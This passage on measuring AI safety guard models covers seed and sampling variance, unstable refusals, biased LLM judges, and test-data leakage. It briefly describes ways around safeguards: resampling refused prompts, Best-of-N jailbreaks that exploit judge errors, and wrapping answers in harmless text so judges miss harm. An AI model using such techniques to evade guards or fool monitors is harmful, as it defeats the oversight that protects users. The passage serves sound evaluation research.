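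To measure the effect of the fix, the company should retrain several guards with it and several without it, and test each one on all 1,000 prompts. It should also keep a fresh set of prompts for the final comparison, since it designed the fix after looking at the old ones.

Attackers also care about individual prompts, because they can reuse any prompt that gets past guard A. Running both guards and blocking whatever either one flags would help, since only 45 of the 1,000 prompts get past both. But this would also block more harmless prompts, because a false alarm from only one guard would be enough to block a prompt.

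Individual results also matter when a classifier makes decisions about people. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons as well as overall. No court has tested this interpretation. They propose that developers retrain such a system several times and tell its users which cases the versions disagree on, so that a person can review them. The Act's high-risk uses include areas such as hiring and education, so most guard models probably fall outside these rules. A company could still use the same method to decide which flagged prompts its staff should check.

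An average is enough for some purposes. A researcher can compare average scores over several seeds to find out which of two training methods catches more harmful prompts. An operator can use a guard's catch rate to estimate how many harmful prompts will get past it each month, provided the prompts resemble those in the test and one miss does about as much harm as another. If the guard misses 90 prompts, the estimate is the same whichever 90 they are.

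## How much of the spread comes from sampling and from the judge?

A safety score can change without any retraining. A language model may answer the same prompts differently the second time, and the judge may grade the same answer differently. These random changes usually move an average over several hundred prompts by a few percentage points at most. A judge that makes the same mistake every time can distort the score far more, and repeating the test won't reveal the mistake.

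Most of this randomness arises when a model generates text. The hypothetical guard model has hardly any, because it computes one score per prompt and compares it with a threshold.

### Temperature and sampling seeds

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a number zᵢ for every possible next token i, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

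T is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a helpful answer, and the refusal token's number is higher by 2. The model then begins a refusal 88% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98% of the time at 0.5. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%, so "temperature 0" means always taking that token (greedy decoding). At higher temperatures, the software picks each token at random according to these probabilities, and a sampling seed determines the picks.

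### Why temperature 0 still varies

A model at temperature 0 often gives different answers to the same prompt, though in theory it should always give the same one. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. As in training, the order in which a computer adds numbers affects the rounding. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

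A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the software adds numbers. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests can slightly change the token probabilities the model computes. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one ranks first, which affects the rest of the answer.

Thinking Machines argues that a model's answers to the same prompt vary at temperature 0 mainly because batch size changes the order in which the software adds numbers. Engineers often blame processor cores that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the company argues that this is not the main cause, since the same batch on the same machine normally gives exactly the same result. To test its explanation, the company's researchers asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000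 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The fix makes the model slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. Only a team that runs the model itself can use the fix, because customers of a commercial service can't choose how the company's servers add numbers. Even teams with their own machines can get different answers from each other, since *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors also matter.

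### How often refusals change

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much this randomness affects refusals by giving 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures from 0 to 1 and five seeds. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, the label varied across the 20 answers for 18% to 28% of the prompts.

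Some of these changes were only from refusal to partial compliance. The average over the four models was 24.9%, but it falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. Mixing temperatures also raises the figure. When Larsen fixed the temperature and varied only the seed, labels changed on 5% to 12% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 13% to 24% at temperature 1. However, these ranges compare five answers per prompt instead of 20, which also gives the labels fewer chances to differ.

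The unstable prompts were mostly requests near the edge of what the models refuse, so the headline figure doesn't show that the models often give inconsistent answers to requests for bomb recipes. A prompt counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. Of 112 requests for copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were.

These changes have little effect on the average. Suppose every prompt in the 17.8% were a coin toss between refusal and compliance, which is the worst case, and the other prompts never changed. The compliance rate over 876 prompts would then have a standard deviation of

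√(0.178 × 876 × 0.25) / 876 = 0.007,

or 0.7 percentage points. With 100 prompts it would be 2.1 points.

At a temperature of 0.7, one answer gave the same label as the majority of five on 95.0% of individual prompts, and three answers did so on 97.7%. These figures somewhat overstate agreement, because the one or three answers were among the five that set the majority. Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt.

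An attacker can also repeat a prompt that the model refused. Of the 3,504 model-prompt combinations, 454 produced at least one compliant answer in 20, but a single test would record many of these as refusals. In a typical one of the 454, an attacker could expect to succeed on about the second try.

A team with a limited budget has to choose between repeating prompts and adding new ones. If it tests n prompts with m answers each, the variance of the average score is

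B/n + W/(nm),

where B is the variance between prompts in how often the model complies, and W is the average variance between answers to the same prompt. Suppose B is 0.13, W is 0.03, and the team can afford 1,000 answers. Five answers to each of 200 prompts give a standard deviation of 2.6 points, while one answer to each of 1,000 prompts gives 1.3. New prompts are the better choice for estimating an average, if the team has them. Repeats are the only way to find out which prompts sometimes get through.

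### Agents vary more from task to task

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor, so a small early difference can lead it to a completely different solution. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this effect in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They tested three open models, each with two sets of tools and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

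The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Automated tests decided whether each solution worked, so none of this spread came from a judge. The gap somewhat overstates the problem, since the standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.8 points. But with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, which still supports the researchers' warning that a reported improvement of two or three points may be due to chance.

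Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores steadier, and it lowered one agent's success rate with one set of tools from 31.4% to 20.4%. A safety team that chooses temperature 0 for repeatability may therefore be measuring behaviour that users, who get the model at another temperature, will rarely see.

The average also hides how much results on a single task vary between attempts. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on a typical attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. These were coding tasks, so the figures don't measure how often an agent would carry out a harmful request. But if an agent's willingness varied in the same way, a single run would miss many of the tasks that a persistent attacker could get done.

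### Random errors by the judge

A judge is often a language model too, with its own temperature. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined aisev, an open-source safety evaluation program from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program didn't set a temperature or a seed for its judge, so the judge ran at the provider's default temperature of 1.0. Some borderline items passed in one run and failed in the next, and the verdicts disagreed in up to about half of 20 runs.

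Setting the temperature to 0 made the judge's verdicts more consistent but did not stop them from varying. Over 690 calls to models from two providers, one or two of seven borderline items still received different verdicts, even when Tamba forced the judge to take the most likely token every time. This remedy is also becoming less available, because Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the temperature setting.

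Seven items show that temperature 0 does not guarantee the same verdict, but they are far too few to show how often verdicts change in a full evaluation. They were also borderline, which makes changes most likely. Suppose the verdict is a coin toss for 20 borderline answers out of 500. The number of these marked harmful would have a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.25), or 2.2 answers, which is less than half a percentage point of the total score. This could still matter if a company needs a certain score to release a model and the result is very close to it.

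Larsen ran the judge at temperature 0. When one of the models gave word-for-word identical answers to a prompt, the judge's labels differed in only 0.2% of cases. Answers with small differences in wording are harder to judge consistently. To see how much this mattered, Larsen had a second judge label every answer and kept only the answers on which both judges agreed. The share of prompts with changing labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, which suggests that the judge caused at most about a third of the changes, though this isn't a strict limit because two judges can make the same mistake.

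### Errors that repetition does not remove

Repeated grading averages out a judge's random errors but leaves its bias. Suppose an answer is harmless, but the judge labels it harmful 80% of the time. Grading it five times and taking the majority raises the chance of a wrong label from 80% to 94%.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of judges that score student essays, reports that repeating the scoring reduces random error but not a judge's bias ("replication sharpens a biased estimate"). Some of its judges were consistently too harsh or too lenient. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 removed much of the random variation in their scores, but moved each judge's average by no more than 9 points on a scale of 1,000.

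A safety judge's bias can depend on how an answer is written. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four judges on 100 answers, half of them harmful. They had a language model rewrite the answers in other styles, and a person confirmed that almost none of the correct labels had changed. The judge from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, missed 12% of the harmful answers in their original form and 36% when rewritten to read like stories. All the judges ran at temperature 0, so rerunning the test would mostly have repeated the same mistakes.

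Deliberate attempts to fool the judges worked even better. When Eiras and colleagues put harmless text before and after each answer, WildGuard missed every harmful answer, although it had been the most accurate of the four judges on the original answers.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with people on a much larger scale. The researchers attacked four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 of the answers. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four judges were on average only slightly better than chance. One judge's area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 on answers from one model, so choosing a better threshold would not have helped much.

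The title makes judges sound worse than they are in ordinary use. To reduce labelling, the researchers showed people only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to grade, and kept the harmless answers which that judge had wrongly flagged. A judge could do badly on this set and still grade most answers correctly in a normal evaluation. But the result shows that judges have trouble with the cases that decide whether an attack succeeded.

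Adding more judges is not a reliable solution either. For several kinds of harmful request, the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Judges can also fail together when a customer has its own rules about what is safe. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 judges were generally unlikely to change their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from their usual one.

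Some attacks turn a judge's mistakes into apparent successes. Best-of-N tries many slightly altered versions of a prompt, up to 10,000 in this study, and keeps the answer that a judge rates as most harmful. With that many tries, even a judge with a low false-positive rate is likely to flag a harmless answer. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N appeared to be the most successful attack, but it became the least successful once the researchers accounted for false positives.

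The 150-model study by Chang and colleagues shows that a judge's bias can be large even when almost no sampling noise remains. They collected about 9.6 million answers to jailbreak prompts, and the judge, WildGuard, labeled 52.8% of them as non-refusals, averaged over prompts and models. After checking a sample of the labels by hand, the team corrected the figure to 27.8%, with a 95% interval from 23.0% to 32.4%. WildGuard had mislabeled many refusals as compliance, and collecting more answers from the same models would not have corrected that error.

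### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If a team knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can estimate the true rate. The judge flags harmful answers that it recognises and harmless answers that it gets wrong, so

measured rate = true rate × (1 − FNR) + (1 − true rate) × FPR,

where FNR is the judge's false-negative rate and FPR its false-positive rate. Rearranging gives

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR).

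Suppose the HarmBench judge marks 400 of 1,000 answers as harmful. In the test by Eiras and colleagues, the judge had a false-positive rate of 22% and a false-negative rate of 12% on the original answers. With those error rates, the corrected harmful rate is (0.40 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22 − 0.12), or 27%. As a check, if 273 answers are harmful, the judge correctly flags 88% of them (240) and wrongly flags 22% of the other 727 (160), for a total of 400.

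The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If the tested model writes its answers as stories, the judge's false-positive rate is 14% and its false-negative rate is 36%. The same 400 flags then imply a true rate of 0.26/0.50, or 52%, almost twice as high as before.

Even with the right style of answer, the error rates are estimates. Each one in this example comes from only 50 answers, and that alone gives the corrected 27% a margin of about 13 points either way. To reduce this margin, the team would have to label more answers by hand, because grading more answers with the same judge would not make the error rates more precise.

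The formula also becomes unreliable when the judge is close to guessing. If the judge flags half of the harmful answers and half of the harmless ones, the denominator is zero, and the measured rate contains no information about the true rate.

A judge's error rates from one study can be badly wrong for another. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras and colleagues found that WildGuard had a false-positive rate of 12% and a false-negative rate of 2% on the original answers. Using those rates to correct the 52.8% that Chang and colleagues measured would give 47%, far above the 27.8% from their own check. Part of the difference may arise because Eiras and colleagues tested whether WildGuard recognised harmful answers, while Chang and colleagues used its refusal label. Chang and colleagues also tested small models, whose refusals may be harder to recognise.

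A safer approach is to label a random sample of answers from the evaluation itself, including some that the judge did not flag. The true rate is then

measured rate × precision + (1 − measured rate) × share of unflagged answers that are harmful.

In the first example, 240 of the 400 flagged answers were harmful (a precision of 60%), as were 33 of the 600 unflagged ones (5.5%). The formula gives 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.055, or 27% again. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses only the first term, because the researchers had no human labels for unflagged answers. That term, 24% in this example, excludes false alarms but also leaves out the harmful answers the judge missed.

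### Comparing two models with the same judge

A biased judge can still rank models correctly. If its false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) are the same for both models, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (1 − FPR − FNR). With the HarmBench judge's original error rates, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 6.6 points, with the same model ahead.

The ranking becomes unreliable when the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose two models both give harmful answers 40% of the time, but one answers in plain prose and the other in stories. With the same judge's error rates for the two styles, the measured harmful rate would be 48% for the first model and 34% for the second. The second model would look much safer, and running more seeds would not remove the gap.

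Chang and colleagues faced a similar risk. Two models from the same pretraining run often give nearly identical answers, so the judge might repeat its mistakes on both and make them look more alike than they are. To check, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without seeing the judge's verdicts. Before any correction for noise, the correlation between models from the same pretraining run was higher than between models from different runs by 0.203 with the judge's labels and by 0.156 with the human labels (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). The gap is therefore not just a product of the judge's mistakes, though they may have exaggerated it somewhat.

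## How does test data leak into training, and how is a leak found?

If a guard model's training data included some of the test prompts, or prompts very like them, its score will be too high, and having a second team repeat the test will not correct it. The problem is common. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) cites a running survey of published research that had listed 648 affected papers in 30 fields by mid-2024.

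### Kinds of leakage

The simplest leak is an exact copy, where the same prompt appears in both the training and test data. This can easily happen when developers merge public datasets that share some of their sources. A leak can also be a near-copy, which differs in a few words or only in spacing.

Many datasets also contain several versions of one item. A developer might write one harmful request and have a language model rephrase it in five dialects, or put it into 20 jailbreak templates. If a random split puts some versions in the training set and others in the test set, the guard is tested on a request it was trained on, even though no two texts match.

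Test data can also leak when the training data is newer than the test data. Suppose a new jailbreak template spreads online in March. Prompts collected in April will probably include the template, so a guard trained on them will show up in a test on March prompts as stopping an attack that it could not have recognised in March.

Developers often adjust their data before training, for example by subtracting the average activation from every activation a probe will read. If they calculate that average over the whole dataset, the test examples slightly influence the probe. Choosing a setting, threshold or seed because it scores well on the test set also counts as a leak, even though no test prompt enters the training data.

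### How much do copied prompts raise a score?

The hypothetical guard model caught 91% of 1,000 harmful prompts. Suppose that 20% of those prompts are copies of training prompts, and that the guard catches 99% of the copies. The 91% is then a weighted average, and the catch rate r on the other prompts follows from

0.20 × 0.99 + 0.80 × r = 0.91,

which gives r = 0.89. The leak has added two points. That is less than the 2.5-point margin for a fresh sample of 1,000 prompts, so a new-data replication could easily miss it.

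A leak has to be much larger to make a poor guard look good. If the true catch rate is 75%, the share of copies c must satisfy

0.99c + 0.75(1 − c) = 0.91,

so c = 0.16/0.24, and two thirds of the test prompts would have to be copies.

Leaks in safety data range from a few prompts to almost an entire test set. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, reports that 899 of the 900 items in a public test called PL-Guard were also in the classifier's training data. The developers had added the test set to the training data without noticing, and they dropped it from their evaluation. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on another guard model, reports that 21.3% of the prompts in the Aegis-2.0 test overlapped with the model's training data. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), a study of safety training, the overlap was 196 of 1,000 prompts for one set of harmful requests,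 BeaverTails, but only 2 of 520 for another, AdvBench.

### Why more seeds do not reveal a leak

Every time a guard is retrained, the same copied prompts are in both its training data and its test set. Training with more seeds therefore gives a more precise estimate of the inflated score.

A leak can also make results look steadier. Jordan's formula gives a standard deviation between seeds of 1.1 percentage points for a guard that misses 25% of 1,000 prompts, and 0.67 points for one that misses 9%. If copies of test prompts in the training data raise the first guard's score from 75% to 91%, its scores will also vary less from run to run.

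Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, found a leak that retraining with six seeds would not have revealed on its own. They retrained VulRepair, a model that writes fixes for security flaws in code. The original paper reported that 44% of the model's fixes exactly matched the real fix. Over six seeds, Yadav and Wilson got between 35.1% and 43.5%, with an average of 40.4%. The 95% interval from those runs is about 37% to 44%, so a team that stopped there could reasonably have concluded that the result held up.

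They then looked for copies and found that 796 of the 1,615 distinct test samples were also in the training set. The average fell to 8.9% when they removed these from the training set and retrained, and to 13.2% when they removed them from the test set instead. The best of these 12 clean runs reached 15.8%, less than half the score of the worst leaky run. The two averages differ partly because the first method leaves fewer training examples (4,387 instead of 5,183).

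The figures fit the arithmetic above. About half the test samples were copies, so if the model fixed 13% of the rest, it must have fixed roughly two thirds of the copies to reach 40% overall.

Yadav and Wilson became suspicious when they read individual fixes and saw that the model was using information that appeared only in the repaired code. Most of the duplicates in the dataset probably came from merging two overlapping collections. Reviewers had given the dataset the ACM's "Reusable" badge.

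Copies of test samples can also enter at an earlier stage of training. A later repair model was first trained on a general collection of bug fixes, and Yadav and Wilson found 511 of the model's 1,090 test samples in that collection. A check of only the final training set would have missed them.

### Searching for copied text

The fastest check compares hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Identical texts always have the same hash, but changing a single character almost always changes it. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) stripped spaces and line breaks from the code in four public datasets, then searched for vulnerable test functions that also appeared in training. In DiverseVul, whose developers had already removed duplicates by hashing, 3.3% of these functions still had copies that differed only in spacing. In the other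 three datasets, 0.6%, 12.7% and 18.9% had copies.

To find a copied prompt inside a longer document, developers usually search for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The developers of the *K2-Horizon* (2026) language models searched their training data for runs of eight tokens from 208 benchmarks. They say this method cannot find paraphrased or translated test items.

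Short n-grams match common phrases, so they flag unrelated texts. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), a paper on a guard for AI agents, the measured overlap between training and test data dropped to zero at n = 10. Long n-grams can miss copied text, especially harmful requests, because many of them are short. A nine-word request contains no run of ten words, so a search at n = 10 will miss even an exact copy.

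Jaccard similarity compares two texts by the words they share:

similarity = number of words in both texts / number of words in either text,

counting each distinct word once. Take the request "write a guide to picking a lock". Adding the word "short" before "guide" gives a similarity of 6/7, or 0.86. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which describes a system for checking factual claims, treats anything above 0.7 as a duplicate, so this pair would count. But "explain how to open a door without its key" shares only "a" and "to" with the original. Its similarity is 2/13, or 0.15, and the check would pass it as new.

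An embedding search can find that kind of paraphrase. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search then finds the training text whose embedding is closest to that of each test prompt. Choosing a similarity threshold is difficult because two different questions about locks will also have similar embeddings. *DecomposeRL* removes training claims with a similarity of 0.90 or more to a test claim. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) looks for paraphrases with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.95.

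*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) used text matching and embeddings to shortlist pairs of training samples and benchmark questions, then used a language model to decide which pairs really matched. Only about 0.09% of the post-training samples were removed, but they matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. A small share of the training data can therefore cover a much larger share of a test. *K2-Horizon* reports that at most 0.026% of documents in any part of its data matched a benchmark, but this figure does not show how many test questions had leaked.

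Developers still rarely search for leaked test data by meaning. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reviewed the methods that seven leading developers had disclosed, and all of them compared only wording. Both kinds of search also require the training data, so a second team that has only the finished guard model can't run them.

### Does the leak explain the score?

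Finding copies does not show how much they raised the score, because the guard might have caught those prompts anyway. A team can start to estimate the effect by scoring the copied prompts separately from the rest. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that one image model was about 14 points more accurate on test images with a copy or near-copy in its training data than on the others. This comparison could mislead, because images that people copy often may be easier to recognise.

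Retraining without the copies is a better test. Suppose the company removes the 200 copied prompts from the training data and retrains the guard. If the new guard catches 89% of those prompts instead of 99%, memorization explains the difference. If it still catches 99%, the prompts were easy and the leak did not inflate the score. *StepGuard* (2026), which describes another guard for AI agents, reports that some descriptions of software tools appeared in both its training and test data. Retraining without the overlap caused no systematic drop in performance.

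A leak can also lower a score. In ImageNet, some photographs appear in both the training and validation sets, but 98.6% of them have a different label in each. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* reports that a standard network classified 80.4% of the whole validation set correctly, but only 30.2% of the copied images. The network may have memorized these images and given the labels it learned in training.

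In *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026) measured how duplicate samples affect programs that look for passwords and keys left in source code. Many such programs are trained and tested on SecretBench, a set of 97,479 samples from GitHub. The programs judge a possible secret partly by the code around it, so the researchers compared the 200 characters on either side. This surrounding code was identical to that of another sample in 69.3% of the samples, and a near-copy by Jaccard similarity in a further 8.7%.

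They trained four detectors on a smaller part of the dataset and tested each in three ways. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which combine both kinds of correct answer and both kinds of error. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.

| Detector | All samples | Exact copies removed | Tested only on code with no copy or near-copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT, fully fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
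| GraphCodeBERT, only a small added network trained | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| LSTM, an older kind of neural network | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Random forest, a group of decision trees | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

With all the samples, the random forest looks only slightly worse than the LSTM. On unfamiliar code it is much worse, so the copies hid a real difference between the methods. But the last column may exaggerate the effect of the leak, because code unlike anything else in the dataset could be harder to judge for other reasons.

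The first column also has some use. Programmers copy code, so some of the code a deployed detector checks will match its training data. Attackers also reuse known jailbreaks, and an operator may well want to know how many of those a guard stops. Reporting the result as performance on new prompts is a mistake.

The sharpest drop in scores in this literature has several causes. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned the language model StarCoder2 on BigVul, the dataset in which 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions were copies. The model scored an F1 of 68.3 out of 100 on BigVul's own test set and 3.1 on PrimeVul, a cleaner dataset they had built. Copies can't account for the whole drop, because a detector that flagged only the copied functions would have an F1 of about 23.

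PrimeVul's labels are also more accurate. In earlier manual checks, about 90% of the functions it labels as vulnerable really were, compared with 25% in BigVul. PrimeVul's test set also has newer code. Training StarCoder2 on PrimeVul raised its score there to 18.1, which is still very poor. The BigVul score was a bad guide to performance on better data, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gap came from leakage.

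### Splitting by source and by date

Searching for copies is less important if the developers split the data carefully. A random split can put near-copies in both the training and test sets when the dataset contains many similar items, as some well-known safety datasets do. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured the similarity between the 520 prompts in AdvBench. More than 45% had a similarity of at least 0.95 to another prompt in the set, where 1 means identical, and more than 11% had a similarity of at least 0.99. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates at that threshold, 16%, though the matching sample of mathematics problems had 3.5%.

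These duplicates are within one dataset, so they don't leak into training if a team uses the whole set as a test. But if a team trains a probe on a random 80% of AdvBench and tests it on the rest, a test prompt with one near-copy has an 80% chance of having that copy in the training part. At the 0.95 threshold, at least 36% of the test prompts would have a near-copy in training.

Duplicates also make a test set less informative than an equally large set of distinct prompts. If the hypothetical company's 1,000 prompts were 500 pairs of duplicates, and the guard always gave both prompts in a pair the same label, the margin of error would be 2.5 points instead of 1.8.

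A grouped split keeps all versions of an item together, in either the training set or the test set. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, used one to study whether safety filters for image generators treat English dialects differently. They had 4,616 prompts in standard American English, each with a version in each of five dialects. They put 90% of the original prompts, with their dialect versions, in the training set and the rest in the test set. If they had split the individual texts 90/10 at random, almost every test prompt would have had another version in the training set, because the chance that all five others also landed in the test set is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

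Kim and colleagues then checked the split for leaks. No original prompt appeared on both sides, no texts were identical, and the highest Jaccard similarity between standard-English prompts on opposite sides was 0.68, measured on 5-grams instead of single words. This check could still miss two original prompts that describe the same scene in different words. They also averaged their results over ten seeds, but without the grouping, this would have done little to protect against leakage.

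A grouped split works only if the developers know the groups and choose the right ones. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of 128 widely used datasets of measurements over time, found that the test set was not independent of the training set in 41 of them, because of exact copies in 17 and shared sources in 24. One dataset, for example, tests whether a program can recognise hand movements from muscle signals, but the same five people appear in both training and test sets, so a good score does not show that the program would work on anyone else. For 65 of the datasets, the information needed to check the sources was missing.

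Even a sensible grouping can miss related examples. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for finding leaks in medical data, notes that keeping each study on one side of the split does not guarantee independence, because the same patient may appear in more than one study. Collections of jailbreaks have a similar weakness because people repost the same prompts on different sites.

Ding and colleagues note that a random split can also put the repaired version of a function in the training part and the older, vulnerable version in the test part. Programmers tend to fix the same flaw in several places at once, and a random split scatters these nearly identical repairs across both parts. To address these problems in PrimeVul, the team sorted the code by date, used the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for validation and the newest 10% for testing, and did not split up changes that programmers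 had submitted together.

A date-ordered split can miss old text that someone reposted with a new date. It also can't rule out leakage through the classifier's underlying language model, which may have been trained on web pages newer than the test set. If the score drops under such a split, the reason may be that new attacks differ from old ones, which would limit the guard's performance even if nothing had leaked.

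### Which leaks matter most?

Roth compared many kinds of leak on 2,047 public datasets with a median size of about 1,900 rows. Each experiment ran a correct procedure and a leaky one on the same data and measured how much the leak raised the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

| Leak | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling with averages from the whole dataset | 0.000 |
| Using the test set to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
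| Training on later data than the test (14 datasets with real dates) | 0.023 |
| Choosing the best of ten configurations by test score | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten seeds | 0.045 |

In these experiments, preprocessing on the full dataset hardly mattered unless it used the labels or there were many features relative to the number of examples, although textbooks warn about it prominently. Choosing features on the full dataset raised the AUC by 0.018 on average in datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows. A probe may read thousands of activations and learn from only a few hundred examples, so a developer who uses the whole dataset to choose which activations to keep could inflate the probe's AUC in the same way.

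The figure for seeds is less certain than it looks. In a second experiment, picking the best of ten seeds raised the AUC by 0.016 for random forests and, as expected, not at all for logistic regression. The benefit almost vanished in samples of 5,000 or more. Choosing among configurations still raised the AUC by 0.039 in samples of 10,000, but some of that was a real improvement, because Roth compared the best configuration with one picked at random. Both effects were about twice as large in samples of 100, which is the size of some sets of harmful prompts. (Repeated choices by many teams on one public test set raise further problems.)

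Methods that memorise individual examples more easily gained more from duplicates. Decision trees gained the most and naive Bayes, a very simple statistical classifier, the least. In the secret-detection study, however, the fully fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT lost the least when the copies were removed, although we might expect a large neural network to gain a lot from them. It may have gained little from memorising because it was already good at judging unfamiliar code. Roth used only tabular data, not text or images, so his ranking of the leaks may not hold for guard models.

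### When the file gives away the label

A dataset can reveal the answers even if it contains no copies. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) audited six benchmarks that test whether a model notices danger in a picture. For example, a user asks which camera settings to use for photographing moving trains. The request is harmless if the picture shows a rail yard from above, and dangerous if it shows the view from the track.

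A rule that uses only image size correctly labels 82.3% of the 1,200 cases in the chat part of the MSSBench benchmark. It calls a picture unsafe if its longest side is more than 640 pixels. The rule matched or beat six of the seven commercial models that Barrios and Barrios tested, and only Claude Opus 5.5, at 88.4%, was clearly ahead. The rule works because the benchmark's developers took the safe photographs from one collection and the unsafe ones from the web. A classifier trained on these pictures could learn the same shortcut, and neither searching for copies nor splitting the data by scene would reveal it.

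Barrios and Barrios looked for such cues by training a simple classifier on the properties of each image file, such as its dimensions, size in bytes and format. If this classifier does much better than chance on unseen cases, the files contain information about the label. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.88 on the MSSBench chat cases and no higher than about 0.60 on the other benchmarks. In a related check, a model receives the request without the picture. The best model reached 0.91 this way on the HoliSafe benchmark, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model understands the picture.

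Even when the files contain a cue, a model may not have used it. When Barrios and Barrios resized every picture to the same dimensions, the two open models that had ranked the scenes best did almost as well as before. The commercial models also showed no clear drop in accuracy on cases where the size rule fails.

Barrios and Barrios also released a corrected set of 88 pairs of pictures with matching sizes, on which the size rule is right exactly half the time. A metadata classifier retrained on this set still reached 0.60, but this estimate is very uncertain with so few pairs. The check can find only the cues that an auditor gives the classifier, so a metadata classifier could miss any difference in style between photographs from different sources.

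## What is lost when everyone tests on the same public split?

Choosing between classifiers by their test scores is a form of leakage, and the error can build up when developers do it repeatedly. Suppose the hypothetical company tests two versions of its guard model on the same 1,000 harmful prompts and keeps the one that catches more. If the versions are equally good but disagree on 90 prompts, the winner's score will be about four prompts too high on average, just by luck. The company then adjusts the winner and compares again. Each choice partly favors whatever happens to work on those 1,000 prompts, so the score becomes a worse guide to how the guard will do on others. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it can also happen across a whole field when teams build on whichever published method scored best on a public test.

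### Classifiers fixed in advance

Reusing a test set is fairly safe if the developers settle on all their classifiers before they see any scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound. For k classifiers and n random test examples, the chance that at least one score is more than ε away from its true value is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n).

The exponential comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average of n independent results lands far from its true value. The factor k covers the worst case, in which no two classifiers are ever unlucky on the same sample. Setting the expression to 5% and solving for ε gives

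ε = √(ln(2k/0.05) / (2n)).

With 1,000 prompts, ε is 4.3 percentage points for one classifier and 7.3 for a thousand. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of k. Even for one classifier, it is wider than the 1.8 points used for the guard so far, because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and holds for any catch rate. Allowing for a thousand guards in the same way would widen the 1.8 points to about 3.7.

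### Why feedback can do more damage

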